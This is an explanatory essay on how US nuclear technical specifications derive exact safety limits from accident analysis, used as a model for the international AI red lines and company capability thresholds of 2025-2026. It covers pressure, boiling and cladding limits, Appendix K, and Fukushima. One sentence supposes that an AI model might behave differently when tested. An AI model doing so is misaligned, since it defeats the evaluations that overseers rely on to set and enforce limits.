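# Nuclear Technical Specifications as a Model for AI Red Lines

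## What technical specifications and AI red lines are

A nuclear power plant in the United States keeps diesel generators on site to run the pumps that cool the reactor if the electricity grid fails. Suppose a plant has two generators and one breaks. The plant's licence limits how long the reactor may keep running with only one, so the operators don't have to work out how serious the failure is. In an example from *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013), a guide for the Union of Concerned Scientists, the limit is seven days. If the repair takes longer, the operators must shut the reactor down. If the second generator also fails, the limit drops to hours.

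These rules belong to the plant's technical specifications, which form Appendix A of its operating licence. The specifications contain numerical limits, equipment requirements, the actions required when the plant does not meet one of them, and the tests that show whether it does. Some people want rules with similar force for artificial intelligence. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on what AI systems must never do and what nobody may use them for, and several AI companies already publish levels of ability at which they promise to act. Both the Call and the companies draw comparisons with nuclear safety.

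A reactor core is the assembly of uranium fuel in which nuclear reactions produce heat. The fuel sits inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, which keep the radioactive material in. Water flows past the tubes and carries the heat away through a closed circuit made up of a vessel and pipes. The walls of this circuit are called the coolant pressure boundary. The containment is a sealed structure around the circuit that holds in whatever escapes from it. The cladding, coolant pressure boundary and containment are three barriers between the radioactive material and the public.

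An operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, allows a company to run a particular reactor under stated conditions. To get one, the company files a safety analysis, which contains calculations of how the plant would behave in hypothetical accidents, such as the break of a large coolant pipe. Engineers derive limits from the design basis accidents, which are those the plant must be able to withstand. The company proposes its technical specifications in the same application, along with a summary of the reasons for them, known as the Bases.

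### The categories of the rule

The governing regulation, *Technical specifications* (title 10, section 50.36 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR 50.36), requires an operating reactor's specifications to include items in five categories.

A safety limit is a bound on a process variable, such as coolant pressure, that protects one of the physical barriers. If a plant exceeds a safety limit, the company must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, establish the cause, and wait for the NRC's authorization before restarting. The same category includes limiting safety system settings, the values at which automatic protection acts. Each setting must leave enough room for the protection to correct the problem before the variable reaches the safety limit.

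A limiting condition for operation sets the lowest functional capability or performance that safe operation requires of equipment. The rule about the two diesel generators is an example. Failing to meet one of these conditions has milder consequences than violating a safety limit. The company either shuts down the reactor or follows any remedial action the specifications permit until it meets the condition again.

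Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show the plant is inside its limits. Design features are parts of the plant's design, such as construction materials and geometric arrangements, that would significantly affect safety if changed and that no other category covers. Administrative controls deal with the organization's management, procedures, record-keeping, audits and reports.

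Lochbaum gives an example of how exact technical specifications can be. Some reactors have accumulators, tanks of water under nitrogen pressure that empty into the reactor vessel if a coolant pipe breaks. The standard specifications for Westinghouse plants require four accumulators when the reactor is at power. At least once every 12 hours, operators must verify that each tank's isolation valves are open and that it holds between 7,853 and 8,171 gallons. According to the Bases, four are required because the safety analysis finds that the water from three is enough and assumes that the contents of one will pour out through the break.

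This is what the regulation means by specifications "derived from the analyses and evaluation" in the safety analysis report. In a plainer example from the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specification limit is also 1,325.

However, technical specifications do not come entirely from the safety analysis, because the same paragraph of the regulation lets the Commission add any others it finds appropriate. The rule's history also shows how much room there was for disagreement about what belonged in them. The rule dates from December 1968. For older licences with no designated specifications, it treated the entire safety analysis report as the specifications, which made compliance awkward. Companies then wrote their specifications plant by plant, and according to the NRC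 manual the results varied widely in technical content and in how company staff and inspectors interpreted them. In the 1970s the NRC began issuing standard versions for each reactor design, and it issued an improved set in April 1995.

In July 1995 the NRC amended the regulation to include four criteria for deciding what needs a limiting condition. An item needs one if it meets any of them:

- it is an instrument that detects a significant degradation of the coolant boundary and indicates it in the control room;
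- it is a variable, design feature or operating restriction that the accident analysis takes as a starting condition;
- it is equipment on the main path by which the plant copes with a design basis accident;
- operating experience or probabilistic risk assessment (a calculation of how likely various combinations of failures are) has shown it to be significant to public health and safety.

Companies can also use the criteria to justify removing items from the specifications. Revising a specification is slow and costly, according to the manual, so companies benefit from moving items that do not meet the criteria to another form of control, as happened with fire suppression systems. The criterion about operating experience matters for the comparison with AI because it allows a limit to be based on what has gone wrong in practice, without calculating a design basis accident.

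Other countries have much the same system under different names. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends "operational limits and conditions" in *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*, a non-binding 2022 guide. These include safety limits, safety system settings, limits for normal operation, surveillance requirements and action statements, all based on a safety analysis of the individual plant. The guide also recommends that limits use values operators can measure or identify directly, and that the text of each limit make it "clear whether or not a breach has occurred". Under the guide, operators who do not understand what state the plant is in should bring it to a safe state without delay, even if they cannot name a limit it has breached.

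In the United Kingdom the equivalents are "operating rules". Every nuclear site licence requires the operator to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the facility is safe enough. The safety case must identify the limits that keep the facility safe. British power stations adopted the American format when Sizewell B was built and later extended it to their gas-cooled reactors. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) revised its guide for inspectors, *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, in May 2026. Under the guide, inspectors should look for a "golden thread" linking each rule to the safety case, and should be suspicious of rules that management introduced without that link.

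ONR's guide gives the example of a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. Analysis shows that the box can safely hold four canisters but not that it can safely hold five, so the safety limit is four. Protective measures must prevent there being more than two, and the rule in normal operation is one. The safety limit is the largest number shown to be safe, so nobody has to prove that five canisters would be dangerous.

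### Red lines and capability thresholds

An AI red line is a behaviour, capability or use of AI that proponents of the line say must not occur or be permitted. The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes red lines on use from red lines on behaviour. A red line on use restricts what people may do with a system. For example, nobody may deploy it for mass surveillance, even if it is technically capable of that. A red line on behaviour restricts the system's design, so that it refuses to help with a biological weapon no matter who asks or how cleverly they do it.

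A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that, under a developer's own framework, triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as monitoring, limiting access, or protecting the model's weights (the trained parameters, which would let anyone who stole them run the model). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such frameworks.

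A red line is therefore something like a safety limit, and a capability threshold is closer to a limiting condition for operation, since the developer expects to reach it and has said in advance what it will do. The second comparison is imperfect, because a plant operator gets back inside the limit by repairing the generator, whereas a developer whose model has acquired a dangerous ability will usually keep the model and add safeguards. The campaign for red lines also tends not to distinguish the two terms. Its organizers describe the companies' frameworks as red lines on behaviour that have started to become operational.

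The OECD.AI essay calls for red lines precise enough to test whether a system will cross them. It suggests defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. According to the essay, this should work reasonably well for self-replication, where a system copies itself without human approval, because the actions are identifiable. It is much harder for "power-seeking", because a system that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless task is also acquiring resources.

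### The Global Call and what came of it

The Call launched on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 200 prominent individuals and 50 organizations signed at the outset, and by mid-2026 the organizers counted over 300 individuals, 90 organizations, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and 15 Nobel or Turing prize winners. Signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Some signatories work at the companies that red lines would constrain, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

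They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The campaign gives examples, such as keeping nuclear launch decisions away from AI systems and forbidding the development of systems that people cannot immediately shut down, but it endorses no particular line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It also describes more modest results that would count as progress by the deadline: a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that starts them.

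The follow-up meetings produced much more agreement on subjects than on where to draw lines. The organizers report that six areas, from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety, came up independently at every workshop. In December 2025 The Future Society gathered 76 experts from 16 countries in London, and its account, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, states that the red lines it lists do not represent a full consensus. Participants who discussed AI systems improving other AI systems found that any particular limit looked arbitrary, because the process is continuous and has already begun. Many preferred to work through existing laws and coalitions rather than wait for a treaty.

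In the autumn of 2026, governments and companies took several steps, but not those the signatories had asked for. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international body to oversee it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). These measures are closer to ways of enforcing red lines than to red lines themselves. A week later, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (Euronews, 2026) reported on a text that its signatories were to regard as "morally binding". On 9 November, governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a call from Paris for independent assessments and better incident reporting. The French communiqué set no timetable or sanctions, according to *International security of the AI*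 (Libnanews, 2026).

Autonomous weapons are the most telling case because states had been discussing them for well over a decade before the Call listed them among its examples. On 21 November, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules. A proposal by seven countries to open negotiations failed, and activists blamed Russia and the United States, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Three days later, the UN Secretary-General asked for safeguards within a year, judging by the headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). At the start of December, governments had not reached the agreement that the Call wanted by the end of the month, and the last meeting left on the organizers' calendar was the G20 summit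 in mid-December.

### What writers on AI have taken from nuclear practice

AI is often compared to nuclear technology, but few of the comparisons concern how power stations are run. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about governing AI and sorts them into four areas: the early years of atomic research, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Much of this literature is about bombs and treaties. Writers have studied why the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, adapted deterrence theory to rival AI projects, and debated whether there should be an IAEA for AI.

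The work on domestic regulation is newer and comes closer to technical specifications. Hatz finds that researchers in this area recommend that developers set acceptable levels of risk in advance and that a single outside body oversee them. Wasil and colleagues borrow "affirmative safety" from nuclear regulation. Under this approach, developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below a set threshold. Ortega proposes that developers decide beforehand which events they will report as incidents.

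Critics reply that the domains are too different. AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies dominate it, outsiders find it hard to verify, and there is no shared view of its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful because it supplies vocabulary and warnings and makes ambitious proposals discussable. She also counts finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI as a result. This seems right, but it sets a fairly low bar. Her survey does not cover technical specifications. The literature she describes has adopted the principle that an operator must demonstrate safety in advance, but it includes little about how a regulator turns that principle into a number that control room staff can check every 12 hours.

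In a reactor, the step usually relies on a validated model, a calculation method whose predictions engineers have compared with experiments and whose error they have quantified for the conditions of use. The OECD.AI essay argues that developers of current language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay behind a red line, because the models' internal workings are opaque and people keep finding inputs that defeat the safeguards. It concludes that regulators should set the required level of safety anyway, as they do for nuclear power, and that a developer who cannot meet it must redesign. An earlier statement by an international group of scientists, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise puts the burden of proof on developers. It suggests they might meet it through empirical testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof,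 but agreeing that developers carry the burden does not settle what evidence would be enough.

A limit can be exact in two senses. Its wording can be exact, so that anyone can tell whether a plant or an AI system has breached it, and some red lines could probably manage that. The accumulator's 7,853 gallons is also exact in a second sense, because a calculation connects the water in the tank to what would happen to the fuel. Nobody has a comparable calculation that connects an AI model's test score to the harm the model would do. Whether AI limits can be as exact as technical specifications without such a calculation depends partly on how much of the nuclear system's exactness comes from calculation and how much from judgement.

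## How accident analysis becomes a safety limit

Engineers derive safety limits in roughly the same order each time. They start with a barrier and ask what would make it fail. They choose a variable that shows how close the failure is, decide the highest value they will accept, and simulate accidents to see how far the variable would rise. Then they set the automatic protection to act early enough to keep the variable below the limit. Some of these steps are calculations, but others are decisions by a committee or a regulator, and the numbers that result from those decisions look just as exact as the calculated ones.

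### The pressure limit

In Westinghouse's pressurized water reactors, high pressure keeps the coolant liquid at around 600°F. The limit on that pressure is a good first example because readers can check it with simple arithmetic. The Bases volume of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005) gives the reasoning for the limit.

The barrier is the coolant pressure boundary, which matters most if the cladding has already failed. The vessel or pipes could rupture, so the safety limit is set on coolant pressure.

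The circuit has a design pressure of 2,500 pounds per square inch (psi), measured from a vacuum. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code for nuclear components allows the pressure in the vessel to exceed this by up to 10% during a transient, a short disturbance such as a sudden loss of electrical demand. A separate code for piping allows 20% for the pipes, valves and fittings. The stricter allowance applies to the whole circuit and gives 2,750 psi. Gauges show pressure above atmospheric pressure, which is about 15 psi, so the safety limit is 2,735 psi on the gauge (psig).

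The limit of 2,735 psig is 10% above design pressure, a margin that engineers settled on through long experience with pressure vessels, not by calculating when the vessel would burst. Before a new plant loads any fuel, its builders test the coolant circuit at 125% of design pressure, so the circuit has already survived more than the limit allows. The NRC is therefore being cautious when it warns in the Bases that exceeding the limit may cause the circuit to fail immediately.

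In the next step, accident analysis, the analysts look for the transient that would raise the pressure most, which at these plants is a complete loss of external load. The turbine suddenly stops taking steam, so the coolant cannot get rid of its heat, and it warms up, expands and raises the pressure. The analysts assume that the reactor does not shut down directly when the turbine does. They also assume that six systems that would normally help do not work, including the relief valves, the spray that cools the pressurizer (the tank that controls the circuit's pressure) and the system that dumps steam past the turbine. They do assume that the steam-side safety valves open at their settings and that the feedwater supply is normal. The safety valves on the coolant circuit must be large enough to hold the pressure under 2,735 psig in these conditions.

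The automatic shutdown, or reactor trip, drops control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction. It has to come well before the limit, because the sensors are slightly inaccurate, their readings drift between calibrations, and the rods take a second or two to fall. Engineers first establish the highest pressure at which a trip would still protect the circuit and then lower the setting to allow for instrument error. The typical values at a Westinghouse plant are:

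| Gauge pressure (psig) | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 2,235 | Normal operation |
| About 2,335 | Relief valves open (the analysis ignores them) |
| About 2,385 | The reactor trips |
| About 2,485 | Safety valves open |
| 2,735 | Safety limit |
| About 3,110 | Pressure test before the first fuel loading |

The required response to a violation also depends on the physical state of the plant. In the 2021 revision of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, a plant that exceeds the pressure limit while the reactor is running has one hour to get back below it and shut down. A plant that is already shut down has only five minutes to get back below the limit, because its steel may be colder and therefore less ductile, which would make the same pressure more dangerous. The specification does not require operators to cool the plant further, because cooling would add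 thermal stress to the stress from the pressure. The limit does not apply during refuelling, when the bolts on the vessel head are not fully tight and the circuit is unlikely to hold pressure.

### The boiling limit and the 95/95 criterion

Pressure is an easy case because the instrument measures the quantity that the limit restricts. Two other safety limits protect the fuel and its cladding, but no control room instrument shows the quantities those limits restrict.

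The first of these concerns boiling. When a little water boils on the surface of a fuel rod, small bubbles break away and carry off heat very efficiently. This nucleate boiling keeps the cladding only slightly hotter than the coolant's boiling point. If the rod produces too much heat for the conditions, the bubbles merge into a film of steam. Steam conducts heat badly, so the cladding temperature jumps, and the hot metal begins to react with the steam and weaken. Engineers call the change from bubbles to a steam film "departure from nucleate boiling" (DNB).

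The amount of heat that causes a sudden jump in fuel rod temperature depends on the pressure, the flow, the water temperature and the shape of the rod bundle, and no theory predicts it accurately from first principles. Reactor designers therefore build bundles of electrically heated rods, pump water past them at reactor pressure, and raise the power until a thermocouple records the jump. They repeat this under many combinations of conditions and fit an equation, called a correlation, to the results. Westinghouse based its WRB-1 correlation on more than a thousand such measurements.

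The safety limit is a minimum ratio of the heat flux at which the correlation predicts DNB to the actual heat flux at the same place. Heat flux is the heat passing through each unit of rod surface. If the correlation were perfect, any ratio above 1 would be safe. The limit has to be higher because the correlation is imperfect, and the scatter in the experiments determines how much higher.

The NRC criterion is that there must be at least a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the hottest rod in the core does not experience DNB. The usual way to turn this into a number is to divide the measured heat flux by the predicted one for every test. If the results have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, and follow a normal distribution, then:

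limit = 1 ÷ (m − K × s)

The factor K covers both percentages. With unlimited data it would be 1.645, the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a normal distribution in one tail. With limited data, the average and the standard deviation are uncertain, so K has to be larger to give 95% confidence. It is about 1.73 for a thousand tests and about 2.4 for twenty. With a thousand tests, a correlation that is right on average and has a standard deviation of 8.5% has a limit of 1 ÷ (1 − 1.73 × 0.085), or about 1.17, the value the NRC lists for the Westinghouse correlations. With the same scatter and only twenty tests, the limit would be about 1.26, and the reactor would have to run at lower power only because its designers had done less testing.

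This procedure quantifies its uncertainty without requiring a complete understanding of boiling. It does require many tests in conditions like those in the reactor, because a correlation is reliable only within the range of its data. The NRC therefore requires the steam content of the water leaving the core to stay within the range that the correlation covers, so a plant could in principle breach the limit by entering untested conditions, whatever the calculated ratio was.

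Regulators chose the two 95 percent figures rather than deriving them, and 99 percent would have been just as easy to calculate with. The standard is stricter than it may seem, because it applies to the hottest rod in the core, most rods are much further from DNB, and a rod that briefly experiences DNB does not necessarily fail.

The other limit prevents the centre of the fuel pellets from melting, because molten fuel expands and can split the cladding. The NRC value is 5,080°F for fresh fuel. It falls by 58°F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of energy produced per tonne of uranium, so it is 4,790°F at 50,000 megawatt-days per tonne. The standard specifications put these values in square brackets, which means that each plant substitutes its own.

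No instrument displays the ratio, so for each fuel loading engineers produce curves showing which combinations of reactor power, coolant temperature and pressure are acceptable. Operators can measure all three. The automatic protection system uses the difference in temperature between the water entering and leaving the core, which is proportional to power as long as the water leaving is not boiling. The NRC therefore also requires that water to stay liquid on average.

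### Limits for a broken pipe

The DNB limit covers normal operation and the disturbances that a plant should expect during its lifetime, but not the break of a large coolant pipe. In this loss-of-coolant accident, the pressure collapses within seconds, much of the water turns to steam and escapes, and the core may be uncovered. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel still produces about 7% of its full-power heat at first because fission products keep decaying. Emergency cooling systems, including the accumulators, have to refill the vessel before the cladding is destroyed.

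Section 50.46 of the NRC's regulations sets criteria for this accident. The company must calculate what would happen in a range of pipe breaks and show that:

- the cladding never gets hotter than 2,200°F;
- oxidation nowhere consumes more than 17% of the cladding's thickness;
- the reaction between cladding and steam produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen it would produce if all the cladding around the fuel reacted;
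- the core keeps a shape that water can still cool;
- cooling continues for as long as the fuel needs it.

These are conditions on a calculation, and operators do not monitor them. They affect the control room because the calculation's assumptions, such as the volume of water in the accumulators or the maximum power at any point in the core, become limiting conditions for operation.

The first two numbers come from experiments on cladding, which is made of a zirconium alloy that reacts with hot steam to form a brittle oxide. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as the metal gets hotter. Some of the oxygen dissolves in the remaining metal and makes it brittle too. Emergency water cools the cladding suddenly, which could shatter brittle tubes and spill the pellets into a heap that water might not be able to cool.

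In the early 1970s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory heated short pieces of cladding in steam, cooled them quickly, cut them into rings and squeezed the rings in a press. Brittle rings cracked instead of flattening. The rings became more brittle as oxidation increased, but above about 2,200°F the remaining metal absorbed oxygen so readily that even rings with relatively little oxide could be brittle. The 17% oxidation criterion therefore depends on the 2,200°F criterion, because it is a reasonable boundary only for cladding that has stayed below that temperature.

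### The numbers came before the validation

These tests showed when cladding would become brittle, but not how hot it would get in a real accident. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, had to set limits before anyone had good evidence about those temperatures.

As power reactors grew in the 1960s, engineers realized that a large molten core might breach the containment, so public safety depended much more on emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971, experimenters in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model with electrically heated rods. Most of the emergency water flowed around the simulated core and out through the break. The AEC and the manufacturers pointed out, correctly, that the model was a poor copy of a real reactor, but the computer programs used for licensing had not predicted the result.

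In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria that limited cladding temperature to 2,300°F. Opponents of several plants challenged the criteria, and in January 1972 the AEC opened a public hearing on the rule that lasted until July 1973 and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript. The main critics were a coalition of citizens' groups that relied heavily on the Union of Concerned Scientists, especially the physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford. The critics argued that nobody had checked the computer models against a test of a whole reactor system, so the models might be wrong in ways their users did not suspect. One concern was that overheated cladding would swell and block the channels between the rods.

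The manufacturers replied that the criteria were already stricter than necessary. The most damaging testimony for the AEC came from scientists at the laboratories that did its safety research, who said they did not share its confidence in the models.

The AEC issued its final rule at the end of December 1973. It lowered the maximum temperature to 2,200°F and added the 17% limit on oxidation. It also included Appendix K, a set of instructions for doing the calculation, which was its answer to the dispute about the models. Since nobody could say how large the errors were, the AEC required assumptions that would make the calculated temperature too high. Among other things, a company had to assume that:

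- the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe broke;
- the fuel produced 20% more decay heat than the standard of the time predicted;
- emergency water injected while the vessel was still emptying was lost through the break;
- a rod that had stopped boiling efficiently could not start again while the vessel was emptying, even if conditions allowed it.

Full-system evidence came from the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) in Idaho, a working 50-megawatt (thermal) reactor built so that experimenters could break its coolant circuit on purpose. Its first such test with a nuclear core took place in December 1978, five years after the rule. The hottest cladding reached only roughly 960°F, partly because water flowing back through the core cooled the rods early in the accident, an effect Appendix K does not allow companies to count. Later tests of large breaks ran hotter but also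 stayed below 2,200°F. LOFT had only about a sixtieth of the volume of a commercial plant, so engineers still had to argue that the results would hold at full size.

In 1988 the NRC amended section 50.46 so that companies could use realistic calculations instead of Appendix K. Companies that do so must estimate the uncertainty of the calculation and show that the plant would very probably stay within the criteria. NRC guidance accepts a probability of 95%. The criteria did not change, but companies that adopted realistic methods often found they had room to run their reactors at higher power.

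This history suggests that a regulator can set an exact limit before it has a validated model. The 2,200°F limit was in force for about fifteen years before the rules provided for a calculation with a stated error. In 1973 the AEC lacked a validated calculation of the whole accident, but it could base the limit on temperature, which a thermocouple can measure, and it had tests showing how temperature affected the cladding. It also had separate-effects tests, which examine one part of an accident in isolation. In one series, Westinghouse had flooded full-length bundles of heated rods with water from below to see how quickly they cooled.

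Its solution also required knowing which way each assumption would err. More decay heat always makes the cladding hotter, and losing emergency water never makes it cooler, so adding 20% to the heat and discarding some of the water was a sensible way to handle ignorance. In the early 2000s, however, NRC researchers identified effects that Appendix K leaves out and that would raise the temperature, such as boiling in the space where emergency water flows down to the core. Even so, LOFT and later work suggest that the assumptions were comfortably pessimistic overall. A regulator who wanted to do the same for AI would need to know which assumptions about a model are pessimistic, which is harder to say for a system that might behave differently when it is being tested.

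### Accidents that nobody analysed

A limit derived from accident analysis covers only the accidents in the analysis. The best-known example is the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, whose designers originally planned for a tsunami of about 3 metres, based on one that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. The operator, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to about 6 metres in 2009. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, which looked like a generous margin.

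On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the diesel generators started, as the safety analysis said they should. Less than an hour later a tsunami of about 14 or 15 metres flooded the site. It disabled the generators serving the four oldest reactors or the equipment that distributed the generators' power, and the three reactors that had been running melted down.

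A rule like the American one about diesel generators would not have helped at Fukushima, because the generators worked until the water arrived. Such a rule protects against one generator failing by itself, and the tsunami disabled them together. More precise limits would not have helped either, because the mistake was in choosing which accident to plan for.

TEPCO had warnings about that choice. In 2008, its own staff calculated a possible tsunami height of 15.7 metres, using a government body's assessment of where large earthquakes could occur. Managers doubted the assumptions and asked an engineering society to study them further. Choosing a design basis accident from the hazard therefore took at least as much judgement as the ASME convention does, with much more at stake and much less experience to draw on.

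The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came from a different gap. Analysts had concentrated on the largest pipe breaks, assuming that a plant able to survive those could survive smaller leaks. The accident began when a relief valve stuck open. The operators didn't know they had a small leak, and misleading instrument readings led them to reduce the emergency cooling, so the physical margins for a large break did little to help.

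After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to reassess their flood and earthquake hazards. It also required them to keep portable pumps and generators to connect if all the permanent ones failed. The portable equipment seems to be the better general response, because it does not depend on having predicted the right accident.

### The oxidation limit and older fuel

The 17% criterion had a different problem. The Oak Ridge rings came from fresh cladding, but companies gradually learned to keep fuel in the reactor longer, which increased its burnup, the energy produced by each tonne of uranium. Over years in a reactor, cladding slowly corrodes in the coolant and absorbs hydrogen as it does.

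In the 2000s, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory repeated the ring tests with cladding that contained hydrogen, including some from used fuel rods. They found that this cladding could become brittle well before oxidation reached 17%, even when the temperature stayed below 2,200°F. The hydrogen lets the metal absorb more oxygen and makes it more sensitive to the oxygen it absorbs. They also found that some alloys, if kept hot long enough, began to oxidize much faster than the standard equations predicted.

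The regulation's exact limit was therefore wrong for some fuel. In 2014 the NRC proposed replacing it with a limit that falls as the hydrogen content rises. Its staff sent the commissioners a final version in 2016, but the commissioners did not adopt it in the years that followed. The staff had meanwhile checked the operating plants and concluded that their fuel would stay cool enough, or oxidize little enough, to remain ductile even without the new limit.

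This is partly reassuring, since the researchers could discover the error only because the limit rested on a test they could repeat on new material. They knew what "brittle" meant in the original experiments and could show that the boundary had moved. It is less reassuring that the NRC had known about the problem for years and still had the old number in its rules. A fixed limit is valuable partly because it is hard to change, but that also makes it hard to correct.

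### The 2026 proposal to allow alternatives

In July 2026 the NRC proposed adding two sections to its regulations that would let companies put forward their own acceptance criteria in place of the prescribed numbers. The proposal is part of *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a set of changes that responds to a May 2025 executive order from President Trump to revise the agency's regulations. The alternatives could be "risk-informed", meaning that they draw on estimates of how likely accidents are, or "performance-based", meaning that they specify a result and leave the method open. Their use would be voluntary, so plants could keep their current limits.

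The NRC argues that many of its numerical limits, on quantities such as temperature, pressure and dose, reflect what engineers knew when it wrote them. A company that wants to use a different number currently has to request an exemption, which costs money and may be refused. The agency considered revising the limits one by one but decided this would take too much work and might disrupt the licences of existing reactors. The 2,200°F and 17% criteria are presumably among the numbers a company could seek to replace. There is a good case for allowing this in some reactors, because the tests behind those numbers concern zirconium alloys in steam and don't apply to a design that uses neither.

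Other parts of the proposal affect the earlier steps in the derivation:

- Companies could propose a different design basis accident for the systems that control the chain reaction. At present they must analyse the ejection or dropping of a control rod.
- New definitions and draft guidance would provide thresholds for deciding which events belong in the design basis. The executive order asked for assessments that concentrate on "credible, realistic risks".
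- Companies could change some calculation methods without asking the NRC first, provided that they ran an acceptable programme for verifying and validating their models and quantifying the uncertainty.
- The rules on construction permits would lose a sentence about loss-of-coolant analysis. One reason is that people could take it to mean that the method must be fully developed and validated before construction starts.

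The thresholds for the design basis deserve the most scrutiny, since TEPCO's managers also thought they were concentrating on credible risks. Clear thresholds would at least make it easier to examine decisions about which risks are credible, but they are only as good as the data on rare events, which Fukushima lacked. The change on validation is easier to defend. It would give companies more responsibility for showing that their models work and openly allow validation to finish after construction begins, which is consistent with how the original rules developed.

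Alternative criteria are harder to judge than fixed limits. Any inspector or member of the public can check whether 2,150°F is below 2,200°F, but assessing a criterion that a company devised for its own design takes expertise, and the NRC is losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC plans to record the alternatives it approves, and its reasons, so that later applicants can use them. If this works, the agency would in effect build a new collection of fixed numbers, each with a more recent justification than the 1973 ones.

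The public had until 31 August to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC has since finalized two other rules under the same executive order, one from October on reusing test data from government reactor projects and one from 3 November on contested licensing hearings, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains. By early December the NRC did not appear to have finalized the July proposal, so a company that wants a different number still needs an exemption.

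## How a limiting condition for operation works

A reactor that exceeds a safety limit has to shut down. In the NRC's 2021 standard specifications for Westinghouse plants, the safety limits and the responses to a violation fit on one page. The specification for the plant's AC electricity supply, a limiting condition, takes up eighteen pages. About five cover what to do when part of the supply is unavailable, and the rest cover tests.

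Unlike exceeding a safety limit, occasionally missing a limiting condition is an expected part of running a plant. Generators break, and they also need maintenance, during which they may not be able to start in an emergency. The licence therefore prescribes a response to each foreseeable shortfall. Operators who carry out the response on time are complying with the licence, and they don't need the NRC's permission to keep running or to return to normal afterwards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company has to notify the NRC only if separate reporting rules cover the event, as they do for a shutdown that the specifications require.

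### What needs a limiting condition

Requirements at Westinghouse plants illustrate three of the regulation's four criteria. The plants must have working instruments that detect coolant leaks, because these reveal damage to the coolant pressure boundary. They must also keep coolant pressure, temperature and flow within set values at power. The accident calculations start from those values, so they would prove little about a plant that was already running hotter. Diesel generators qualify because they are part of the main means of coping with an accident. Analysts usually assume that the grid fails when a large coolant pipe breaks, so the emergency pumps need another source of power.

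The criterion about operating experience and risk assessment covers items such as the remote shutdown system, a set of controls outside the control room. Operators would use it to shut the reactor down and keep it stable if, for example, a fire forced them out. *Remote Shutdown System*, in the Bases for the McGuire plant in North Carolina, describes the system as an "important contributor to the reduction of unit risk to accidents".

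Three of the criteria are tied to the safety analysis, although the link is indirect for leak detection. The analysis assumes that a pipe breaks, and the instruments give operators a chance to find the crack first. A company whose licence was issued before 18 August 1995 does not have to revise its specifications to match the criteria, so the list of items covered by limiting conditions still varies between plants.

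### Why there are two of everything

The safety analysis has to show that the plant survives each design basis accident even if one piece of safety equipment fails at the same time. This requirement, called the single-failure criterion, is why a plant has two diesel generators when one could power enough pumps.

In April 1980 the NRC wrote to every power reactor owner because some seemed to have misunderstood what this meant for their specifications. The letter, *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), explained that limiting conditions preserve the criterion by requiring all redundant equipment to work. When one generator breaks, the plant can still cope with an accident, but not necessarily with an accident and another failure. The NRC described the allowed outage time as a "temporary relaxation" of the criterion. For those few days the plant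 runs, with the regulator's agreement, below the standard used in its own safety analysis. The criterion cannot be used to determine how long the relaxation should last.

Each limiting condition normally covers the loss of one item. Because there are too many combinations of failures to list, the NRC relied on a broad definition of "operable" and a catch-all rule for situations the individual specifications leave out.

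### What counts as operable

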